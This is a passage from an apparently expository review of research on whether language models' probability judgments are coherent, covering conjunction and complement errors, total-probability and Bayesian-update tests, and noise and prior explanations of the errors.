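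Sessions in which GPT-5 made more conjunction errors also had more errors on "or" questions, with a correlation of 0.97. Among people, the correlation was 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error in GPT-5. A simpler explanation is that one kind of error implies the other if the model's probabilities for a statement and its opposite sum to 1. The opposite of "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is "Biden wins both". The model would then give "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" a lower probability than "Trump wins Ohio" exactly when it gave "Biden wins both" a higher probability than "Biden wins Ohio". Each session included all the combinations of candidates, so the two error rates would be equal in a model that always met this condition.

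GPT-5's training data probably included the election results, but its answers did not simply repeat them. On average it gave Trump about 10 percentage points more than Biden in Georgia, which Biden won.

### Success, failure and conjunctions in short scenarios

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested complements with 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam after attending most classes. They asked for the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate messages, without showing the models their earlier answers. In one run, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing, which add up to 92%.

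The sum exceeded 100% on average for 14 of the 16 models, by between 4.2 points (Gemini Pro 3.1) and 16.6 points (GLM-4.7-flash). GPT-5.4's average excess was 10.0 points, although its sum was below 100% in the exam example. The average sum was below 100% only for Claude Opus 4.6 (by 5.1 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by 7.7 points).

Cho and Koshiyama score models by the probability of success minus the value implied by the probability of failure, or P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), and call a positive score "optimism". But this score equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if we swap success and failure. A model that exaggerates its chances of success can therefore get the same score as one that exaggerates the probability of whatever it is asked about. We can't tell these apart without knowing the true probabilities, so the safer reading is that most of the models give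 too much probability to the outcome in the question.

Post-training can change the direction of this error. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions and found that the sum of the two probabilities was 5.6 to 16.2 points lower in the chat version for all five Qwen pairs, and 15.2 to 40.9 points higher for all four Llama pairs. The excess disappeared in every model when a scenario stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%.

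For five models, they also tested whether "A and B" got a higher probability than A or B alone. In English, the error rates were:

| Model | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% |

These rates come from a small test. Cho and Koshiyama give its size as 50 items in one place and 10 sets in another, and all the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 comparisons. A model with a 14% error rate would still make no errors in 20 independent comparisons about one time in 20. The rates for Sonnet and Gemini also stayed between 0% and 5% in nine other languages, which is some reassurance, although the items were translations of the same ones. Haiku's rate reached 15% in Chinese.

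The same models did much worse when Cho and Koshiyama gave them a scenario with increasingly strong evidence for or against an outcome. Their probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons. The expected direction depends on a judgment about the evidence as well as the probability rules, so this is a different kind of failure.

The 18.8% for GPT-5 and the 0% to 10% here don't show that GPT-5 is less coherent than these models, because Cho and Koshiyama used different events. The conjunction rule is easier to break when one marginal probability is close to 1 and the other is low, as in Missouri and Michigan.

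### Two readouts of the same model

Li and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B the same questions and used two readouts for Qwen. They used 100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions, each with three labels, and so obtained 480 pairs of probabilities for a label and its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
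| Average signed error | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with an error above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Measured by its first tokens, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Measured by the numbers it stated, it did so in only 10, and accepting both was more common. The weights and the questions were the same, so much of the incoherence must depend on how the answer is taken from the model.

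Which system is more coherent also depends on the measure used. Jev had a lower average error than Qwen's stated numbers, but more of Jev's pairs were off by over 0.1, because Qwen's errors were rarer but larger.

Several checks suggest that the large gap in error between Jev and Qwen's first-token readout is real. Randomness between identical requests would produce errors of only about 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen. Among the 253 pairs where the two systems gave a label similar probabilities, Jev's error was still 0.028 and Qwen's 0.257, so Jev's more extreme probabilities alone don't explain its lead. Without the labels that could lead to misread double negatives, Jev's error was 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385, so such misreadings don't explain the gap either.

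Jev's average error was 0.142 when its probability for the label was near 0.5, and 0.018 when it was near 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token error was similar across the scale, at 0.27 to 0.33. Qwen often gave a label a probability near 0 but also gave a low probability to the statement that the label did not apply. The word "not" isn't the main problem, because Qwen gave the complement even less probability when the question described it as "either Y or Z".

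Jev's errors show the imbalance that Zhu and Griffiths found. Exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent probabilities for single labels must average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380. Adding the probabilities of a label and its negation counts this excess once, while adding those of all three labels counts it three times, so they sum to 1.14 instead of 1.

Li and colleagues also tested a rule similar to the conjunction rule. If a label is "entailment", it is not "contradiction", so the probability that it is "entailment" can't be higher than the probability that it is not "contradiction". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of comparisons, and Qwen's first-token readout did so in 14.5%. The average excess was 0.013 for Jev and 0.033 for Qwen. These averages are far below their complement errors, but an inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation.

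These results come from one version of Jev and one language model with its reasoning mode turned off, and each question had just one wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its complement error. So some of that error may come from the wording rather than the logical relation between the questions.

### Broad categories and their parts

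Applications often sort a request first into a broad category, such as banking, and then into a specific label, such as "pay bill". The probability of the category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its labels. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested this with 2,500 inputs on Jev and on Laya, a small open model of the same kind. For each question, both systems give the listed options probabilities that sum to 1, so any incoherence must be between answers to different questions.

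On CLINC150, a dataset of requests with 150 specific labels in ten categories, Jev's category probabilities differed greatly from the sums of its label probabilities, by 0.349 on average. Joy measured this by total variation, the amount of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two sets match. Jev's averages on the other two datasets were 0.219 and 0.257, and Laya's ranged from 0.424 to 0.689. Sending Jev the same CLINC150 questions again changed its label probabilities by only 0.017 on a smaller sample, and reordering the options changed them by 0.062.

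However, Joy's test is less strict than it seems, because the question about broad categories did not list the labels in each one. When a user asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.000. It then favoured the category "utility" and gave "banking" zero, although the dataset puts "pay bill" under banking. This is a reasonable interpretation of "utility", and the two answers need not conflict if the model had no information about which labels made up the category. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the labels in every question. Joy also warns that changes in the instructions and options may explain some of the disagreement.

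The disagreement matters to people building applications, whether or not it is strictly incoherent. Joy calculated a second probability for each label by multiplying the probability of its category by the probability of the label given that category. Choosing labels by this second probability instead of the direct one lowered Jev's accuracy on CLINC150 from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%, so a disagreement alone doesn't show which set of answers to trust.

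### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar made the broadest comparison of recent models, using two stocks on each of 50 trading days in late 2025. In each prompt, they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name, and asked for the probability of one of the 14 events described earlier. They scored all 14 answers for each stock-day (a combination of stock and date) together by the Dutch-book profit, which is also the answers' distance from coherence.

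GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models, with an average profit of 0.0021, so changes of about 0.2 percentage points were enough to make its answers coherent on a typical stock-day. This incoherence is small but well above what rounding could produce. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994, or about 20 percentage points.

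The profit separated the models much better than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, while only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether the ranking would stay the same with other prompts or subjects.

All further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, chosen partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. The effects below could be larger or smaller in other models.

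In one experiment, the prompt showed the returns of two stocks side by side. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the 14 probabilities for each stock, then for those of the 16 joint events, such as stock A's return being in the lowest range and stock B's in the highest. Adding the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the profit in the basic test. Questions that linked returns on different days also raised the profit.

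Some increase is unsurprising, since adding events can never lower the profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size, each with the four ranges of stock A and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events combined one range of stock A with every range of stock B, so their probabilities had to sum to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint event used a different range of stock A, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets. In a similar experiment with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

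### Why the conjunction rule is easy to satisfy

The linked sets show how a model can do well on the conjunction rule and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to stock A's return falling between 0 and 1, and 0.10 to each of the four joint events that pair this with a range for stock B's return. No conjunction exceeds either of its parts, as long as the model gives each range for stock B at least 0.10. But exactly one of the four joint events must happen whenever stock A's return is between 0 and 1, so their probabilities should sum to 0.30. They sum to 0.40, which lets a bettor guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked.

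The conjunction rule only sets a maximum for each conjunction's probability. A model could satisfy it by giving every conjunction a very low probability, or by multiplying the two marginals, since the product of two probabilities can't exceed either one.

Equations are harder to satisfy than inequalities because they allow only one value once the other answers are fixed. If a model's answers for a conjunction are off by 0.05, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, most of them may stay below the maximum, but nearly all will break an equation. A model can therefore have a conjunction error rate of 0% and still be substantially incoherent. The rate also gives very little indication of whether the model has accounted for the dependence between A and B.

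### Changes to the prompt

Other details of the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B's answers even when the 14 events and 60 returns stayed the same. Andrews and Sarkar found that its answers became more coherent when they added a count of how many past returns had fallen in each range. When they told the model to do this count itself and then adjust the results using its judgment, its answers became much less coherent. This may be because a printed count gives every session the same starting numbers, while separate sessions can count and adjust differently. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

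Researchers also tested adding seven short notes from the person asking, and most significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest effects came from a user with no forecasting knowledge whose gut feeling was 70%, and from a user who felt "really optimistic about this". A model might reasonably treat such a note as weak evidence about the stock, but then it should adjust all 14 probabilities consistently. Irrelevant notes about the user's morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also made the answers less coherent.

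GPT-OSS-120B was almost fully coherent when one prompt contained all 14 questions. Smaller groups helped only when the questions were closely related. The profit fell when each prompt contained an event and its complement, but rose when the prompts each contained two less closely related events.

Averaging this model's answers to the same prompt over up to five sessions reduced its incoherence only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five.

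OptimismBench also tested GPT-OSS-120B, so the model can be compared on two tasks. In OptimismBench, its probabilities for success and failure exceeded 100% by 6.3 points on average. On the stock questions, its average profit was 0.0021. Each of its two answers, for an event and its complement, is within the profit of a coherent value, so their sum can have missed 100% by at most about 0.4 points on average. The prompts and settings differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but the data in the prompt may matter. The stock prompt supplied 60 numbers from which the model could work out every answer, while the OptimismBench scenarios supplied none, and the excess disappeared when a scenario stated the probability. A model with a low score on questions with data in the prompt may be using the data consistently, but could still be incoherent when it has to rely on its own judgment.

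## What tests of conditional probabilities have found

Asking a model for the probability of B given A lets a tester check whether its answers obey the product rule, the law of total probability and Bayes' theorem. Bayes' theorem requires P(B) × P(A given B) to equal P(A) × P(B given A), since both products equal P(A and B).

A model can satisfy one of these rules and break another. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.40 to rain in Leeds, 0.50 to a late train given rain, and 0.20 to both, which satisfies the product rule. If it also assigns 0.30 to a late train given no rain, the overall probability of a late train should be 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.38. The model would break the law of total probability if it answered 0.30 when asked for that probability directly.

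### Categories and labels

Joy's comparison of broad categories and specific labels also tests the product rule. Joy asked for the request's category, for its label, and, for each category in turn, which label applied if the request belonged to that category. In the dataset, every "pay bill" request belongs to banking, so P("pay bill") should equal P(banking) × P("pay bill" given banking). For the electricity bill request, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.000 and banking zero, so the product is zero whatever the conditional probability was.

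The category results set a minimum for the disagreement between labels. If 0.349 of the probability has to move between categories for two sets of answers to match, at least that much has to move between labels. More may have to move, because the probabilities of individual labels can differ even when the category totals match. Jev's answers on CLINC150 therefore missed the product rule by at least 0.349 on average, and Laya's missed it by at least 0.424 on all three datasets. The reservation about Joy's category question applies here too, because the question did not list which labels belonged to each category.

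Laya's software may add to its incoherence. Before turning the model's scores into probabilities, the software divides them by a number that depends on how many options the question has, about 1.9 for two options and 0.5 for eleven or more. The same scores therefore produce a more confident answer when there are many options.

Multiplying the probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on every dataset. On MASSIVE, a dataset of user requests, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.046 to 0.124.

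### Conditionals read from activations

Dies and colleagues tested conditionals with probes instead of stated probabilities. They applied one probe to single statements and another to sentences of the form "Given x, P". Such a sentence counts as neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P.

The probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" are coherent if they could all come from a single table of probabilities for the nine combinations of true, false and neither for P and x. Dies and colleagues prove that such a table exists exactly when four conditions hold. For example, P could be "The city of Surat is located in India", with probabilities of 0.90 for true, 0.04 for false and 0.06 for neither, and x could be a statement about another city, with a probability of 0.05 for false.

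| Condition on "Given x, P" | Reason | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| It is no more likely to be true than P is | It can be true only if P is true | True: at most 0.90 |
| It is no more likely to be false than P is | It can be false only if P is false | False: at most 0.04 |
| It is at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false | It is neither whenever x is false | Neither: at least 0.05 |
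| Its probability of neither is at most that of P being neither plus that of x being false | One of these must be the case for it to be neither | Neither: at most 0.11 |

Together, these conditions require the probability that "Given x, P" is true to lie between 0.85 and 0.90. The width of this range is at most the probability that x is false. Since Dies and colleagues used only statements x that the probe did not classify as false, the range was often narrow. Even a reading of 0.9001 would fail, because they allowed only for computer rounding error. They also trained and calibrated the two probes separately, so a slight difference in calibration could push a reading out of the range.

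This helps explain why at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for any model and subject. That figure gives little information about how incoherent the other pairs were. It also isn't comparable with the conjunction error rates in the previous section, because the permitted range there often covered a large part of the scale.

Their distance measure provides the missing information about size. Its median for a typical model was 0.015 for city locations, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs, and 0.062 for word definitions. Because it averages the changes to nine probabilities (three for each of P, x and "Given x, P"), it can hide larger individual changes. For example, changing two of the probabilities by 0.11 each and leaving the other seven unchanged gives a distance of 0.052.

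Dies and colleagues also trained a probe on conjunctions of the form "x and P", from which they could calculate the conditional probability by division. The probe gave different probabilities when they reversed the order to "P and x". No coherent joint distribution allows this, because the order of two statements doesn't affect whether both are true. Some of the difference may come from the probe rather than the language model's credences, because the probe's input is a representation of a particular sentence.

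Dies and colleagues used the conditionals mainly to measure how stable a belief is. For each statement P that the probe classified as true, they took other statements x that it classified as true or neither, and counted how many left the probability of "Given x, P" above a threshold. On average, the probability stayed above the threshold for 88% of the statements about cities, 71% of those about drugs and 74% of those about words. Most pairs concern unrelated things, such as the locations of two different cities, so x should rarely change the probability of P much. Some of the failures therefore probably reflect errors in the conditional readings, although weak beliefs can also legitimately fall below the threshold.

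The readings seem to carry some information about the model. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" For each subject, the less stable belief's probability moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. But the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

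### Seven models and hidden causes

Potash ran the most controlled test of the law of total probability on recent models. He took the idea from Scientist AI, a design by the organisation LawZero for a system that predicts instead of pursuing goals. Scientist AI could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence, and the two answers should agree. Potash tested whether current language models' answers already agree in this way without training for it.

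Each model received 1,590 prompts about 95 items of four kinds:

- Sources: reports on a claim, with each source's record of past accuracy. The hidden variable is whether one source is careful or careless, as in the textile plant example.
- Faults: a machine's inspection log. The hidden variable is which of three faults the machine has.
- Claims: real multi-part claims from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset, with invented names so that the models could not answer from memory. The hidden variable is either whether one part of the claim is true or whether one source is careful.
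- Treatments: a table of counts, such as how many batteries from each production line kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. The variable to average over is the production line.

The source, fault and claim items came in two versions, one that stated all the numbers and one that described them in words such as "usually". Potash asked for the probability of the target, the probability of each hidden case, and the probability of the target given each case, each in a separate session. An item with two hidden cases therefore needed five answers, and an item with three needed seven.

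Some of the HoVer questions also test the product rule. One claim had three parts: an American publisher has its headquarters in the Halvard Building, it publishes Corwin Ashby's books, and those books cover certain subjects. Given the records, the exact probability that it publishes Ashby's books was 0.487, and the probability of the whole claim given this was 0.939. The whole claim is false if the publisher does not publish his books, so its probability is the product of these two numbers, about 0.457.

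The table shows the results for hidden variables, leaving out the treatment items. Residuals and wording noise are in log-odds.

| Model | Mean absolute residual | Mean gap in percentage points | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
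| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku, but did not differ significantly from each other. Most of their answers were closer to coherent than their average gaps suggest, with median gaps of 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points.

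The persistent residual is a root mean square over a subset of the items, so a few large errors can raise it above the mean absolute residual. This happened with DeepSeek, which was almost exactly coherent on most items but far off on a few, however the questions were worded.

Four models had persistent residuals whose intervals excluded zero: GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GPT's persistent error was small, but it was detectable because GPT's answers varied so little between wordings. Opus may have an error just as large, since its interval included errors of that size as well as zero.

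Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual and similar wording noise, but Gemini's persistent residual was larger. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would remove much of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's. This is plausible, but the two models' intervals overlap widely, and all the persistent estimates rest on only 57 items.

### Where the residuals were large

When the source and fault items included all the numbers, every model was nearly coherent, with mean residuals of at most 0.055, but the models did worse on the other items.

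| Model | Faults, in words | Sources, in words | Claims, with numbers | Claims, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

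Six of the seven models did well on the faults described in words, so having to turn words into numbers can't be the whole problem. The multi-part claims described in words were the hardest for every model. For these, the model has to judge the sources, work out how probable each part is, and combine the parts. The results therefore don't show that conjunctions alone caused the large residuals.

The models also erred in different directions on these claims. When the items stated the numbers, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its other answers implied by an average of 0.22 log-odds, which typically made the odds about 25% higher. When the items used words, Gemini's direct answers were too low by 0.32 log-odds, or about 27% in odds, while DeepSeek's were too high by 0.19 log-odds. Not all language models therefore overestimate conjunctions, although whether either bias is a sign of factored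 tracking is a separate question.

In every model except GLM, a shared lean accounted for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual. The rest varied from item to item, so adding a fixed correction to these models' answers would leave most of their persistent incoherence in place.

The models did better on simpler checks. Their probabilities for the hidden cases typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to exactly 1 lowered the models' mean residuals by at most 0.07, so errors in the sums were not the main problem.

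The models were also nearly perfect on the treatment items, apart from two errors on the same item. Potash asked how probable it was that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it by a given method regardless of its production line. DeepSeek gave 0.6735 for slow charging, which is the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that kept their capacity. The correct answer, which DeepSeek's other answers implied, was 0.605. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models gave the right values for the other probabilities needed, but they seem to have treated the charging method as something learned about the battery rather than something chosen for it.

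### Which answer to trust when they disagree

In Potash's test, depending on the model, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. This comparison uses only two cases with residuals above 0.5 for GPT and only four for Opus.

Replacing the direct answer with the one implied by the parts would not reliably have brought it closer to the truth. Across all cases, the implied answer was closer in 39% to 49%, depending on the model. Among cases with large residuals, it was closer in 64% for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

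More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least reasoning, about 400 and 500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning produced answers that were no more or less coherent than those from the other wordings. The correlations between reasoning length and the size of the residual ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every confidence interval included zero.

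This comparison covers only the natural variation in length under one setting per model, so we can't infer from it what would happen if we turned reasoning off or set it much higher. The settings also differed between models, because two had no medium level and Potash ran Grok at low to save money.

### Groups and the whole population

The cases in the law of total probability can also be groups of people. Suppose half of a population is under 45, and a model estimates that 60% of the younger half and 40% of the older half support a policy. Its estimate for the whole population should be 50%. If we divide each half into city and country dwellers, the average of the model's estimates for the four smaller groups, weighted by group size, should also be 50%.

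In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates obey the law of total probability. They split a population in two, then kept splitting each part until the groups were small. At each level, they described the groups to a model, combined its estimates and compared the result with those from other levels. They report widespread violations of the law across several subjects and leading models.

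When the models answered as members of the groups described, estimates built from small groups were often closer to human data than a direct estimate for the whole population. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy" and suggest that the models contain relevant information about the groups but do not reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

Averaging could also explain part of the improvement. An estimate built from 16 groups combines 16 answers, so errors that differ between groups partly cancel, which can't happen in a direct estimate based on one answer. Averaging 16 direct answers would be a fairer comparison, though it would not remove an error that all 16 shared.

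In Potash's tests, by contrast, combining the parts gave a better answer less than half the time. The tasks also differed. A model may have read a lot about what young city dwellers think, but in Potash's tests it had to work out from the records whether an invented newspaper was careful. If its estimates of the parts are poor, combining them can make the answer worse.

### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem says how much a piece of evidence should change the odds between two possibilities. If c₁ and c₂ are the possibilities and x is the evidence, then

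P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x) = [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] × [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)].

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested this with token probabilities. In one example, the speaker's favourite author was either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence was the phrase "social observers" after "I prefer reading". Suppose a model assigns Shakespeare four times as much probability as Austen before the evidence, and assigns the phrase twice as much probability after a text that names Austen as after one that names Shakespeare. The odds for Shakespeare over Austen should then fall from 4:1 to 2:1.

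Comparing two authors at a time avoids having to list every possible author. Coherent string probabilities do not guarantee a good result, because the two texts give the author and the evidence in opposite orders.

Imran and colleagues compared the expected and actual changes in log-odds 6,460 times for each model. The correlation between the two is their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC). They tested only pre-trained models, which had not been trained as chat assistants. The table gives results for a smaller and a larger model from each of five families.

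| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
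| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Larger models had higher BCC scores. Across all models, the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. Within the Pythia family, where saved versions from earlier in training are available, the score also tended to rise during training, but that trend was not statistically significant.

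A model can have a high BCC and still update by the wrong amount. If a model always changed its log-odds by 40% of the expected amount, the correlation would be 1. The slope in the table shows the size of the changes and would be 1 for a model that followed Bayes' theorem exactly. Qwen's best slope was 0.482, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 typically multiplied them by only about 2. Even this model changed its odds in the wrong direction in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

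The low slopes may understate how much the models learned from the evidence. Slopes were lower when the evidence phrases were very improbable. A phrase shares probability with everything else the writer could have said, so its probability is an imperfect measure of how probable the evidence is. Errors in the expected changes would also flatten the slope, even if the model updated correctly given its beliefs about the evidence.

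The choice of score may also explain a conflict with earlier work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues hypothesise that an error-based score can penalise a model for making more confident predictions, which a correlation does not do. The models they tested had at most about 15 billion parameters, so their result may not carry over to current chat models.

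*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adapts the BCC to games, using either a model's stated beliefs about its opponent or beliefs read by a probe. It calculates the expected change from the actual probabilities of the opponent's actions. This makes a low score harder to interpret, because a player could update perfectly on its own view of how the opponent behaves and still score badly if that view is wrong. Testing coherence alone would require using the player's own probabilities for the opponent's actions.

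### Judging "if A, then B"

Orth and colleagues gave four older models "if A, then B" sentences drawn from 12 everyday scenarios. A supported B in a third of the sentences, counted against B in another third, and was irrelevant to B in the rest.

The researchers asked separately for P(B given A), the probability of the "if" sentence and how acceptable the sentence was. They estimated how the two ratings of the sentence depended on P(B given A) and on the connection between A and B. The table gives the results for simple prompts without examples. The first column shows how much the rating rose, on a scale of length 1, as P(B given A) went from 0 to 1 in sentences where A was irrelevant to B. The other columns compare ratings of other sentences with ratings of these sentences at the same P(B given A).

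| Model | Effect of P(B given A) | A supports B | A counts against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.21 | +0.30 | +0.20 |

Llama 70B came closest to rating the sentences by conditional probability alone. Qwen 72B gave much more weight to the connection between A and B. It rated sentences higher even when A counted against B than when the two were unrelated, so it was partly penalising the lack of any connection.

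The connection between A and B also changed how strongly P(B given A) affected the ratings. For Llama 8B, the effect of P(B given A) was 0.28 larger in sentences where A supported B than in sentences where A was irrelevant to B. Subtracting a fixed amount for relevance would therefore not turn these ratings into conditional probabilities.

The prompt also made a large difference. When Orth and colleagues added three examples, the effect of support on Llama 70B's ratings rose from 0.01 to 0.19, and when they instead asked the model to reason step by step, the effect rose to 0.31. If a tester used such ratings as P(B given A), and P(A) was 0.5, a rating 0.30 too high would raise the implied probability of "A and B" by 0.15.

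With the simple prompts, asking the models how probable a sentence was, instead of how acceptable, changed the average rating by at most 0.06. Using the word "probable" is therefore not enough to get a conditional probability. The models combined relevance and P(B given A) less consistently than people do, and larger models were not always closer to people.

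## Noise, priors and wording as explanations

A model can give incoherent answers without having separate beliefs about A and B. Its credences could be coherent, with errors arising only when it turns them into answers. It could also interpret two questions about the same proposition differently, or answer different questions from different points of view. Each would produce a different pattern in the answers that a tester can look for.

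### Noise in reading a coherent probability

People's probability judgments are often incoherent too. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that the underlying probabilities are coherent but that people misread them at random. Suppose someone estimates the probability of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. They miscount each day with probability d, taking a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. The value of d is the same for both kinds of mistake and for every event, including "no rain" and "rain and wind".

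If it rained on a proportion P of the days, the person correctly counts P(1 − d) of them as rainy and wrongly adds (1 − P)d. The average estimate is therefore

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.26 on average, and 0.8 becomes 0.74. Random mistakes produce a bias because, when rain is rare, there are more dry days to mistake for rainy ones than rainy days to mistake for dry ones. The bias is d(1 − 2P), which is zero at 0.5 and grows in size towards either end of the scale.

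### A pull towards a prior

In the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and Griffiths apply to language models, the person makes no mistakes but looks at only N remembered days. If x of them were rainy, x/N would be a poor estimate when N is small, since three dry days don't show that it never rains. The person therefore combines the sample with a prior, a symmetric Beta distribution with parameter β. This has the same effect as adding β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry ones, so the estimate is

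(x + β)/(N + 2β).

If the underlying probability is θ, then x is Nθ on average, and the average estimate is

[N/(N + 2β)] × θ + β/(N + 2β).

This is the noise formula again, with d = β/(N + 2β). When N = 8 and β = 1, d is 0.1. The two accounts predict the same averages for a given d, so we cannot determine which is right from average answers.

Individual answers might distinguish the Bayesian Sampler from Costello and Watts's noise model. With N = 8 and β = 1, the Bayesian Sampler can only produce 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Its answers vary most when θ is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.08 when θ is 0.9. In Costello and Watts's model, the person checks every memory each time, so the variance is the same for all events. Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question five times and found that the language models' answers varied most in the middle of the scale. But a noise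 account in which the person also draws a limited sample predicts the same pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results do not separate the accounts.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of how language models predict words. Their argument assumes that the order of words in a text does not affect its probability. Under that assumption, predicting the next word is equivalent to averaging over possible values of θ, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt, and the prompt plays the role of the samples. Word order does matter, but they describe the assumption as a useful approximation. They also assume that models report θ truthfully. The formula may describe the pattern of answers well even if this explanation of its origin is wrong.

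### The same bias in every unbalanced sum

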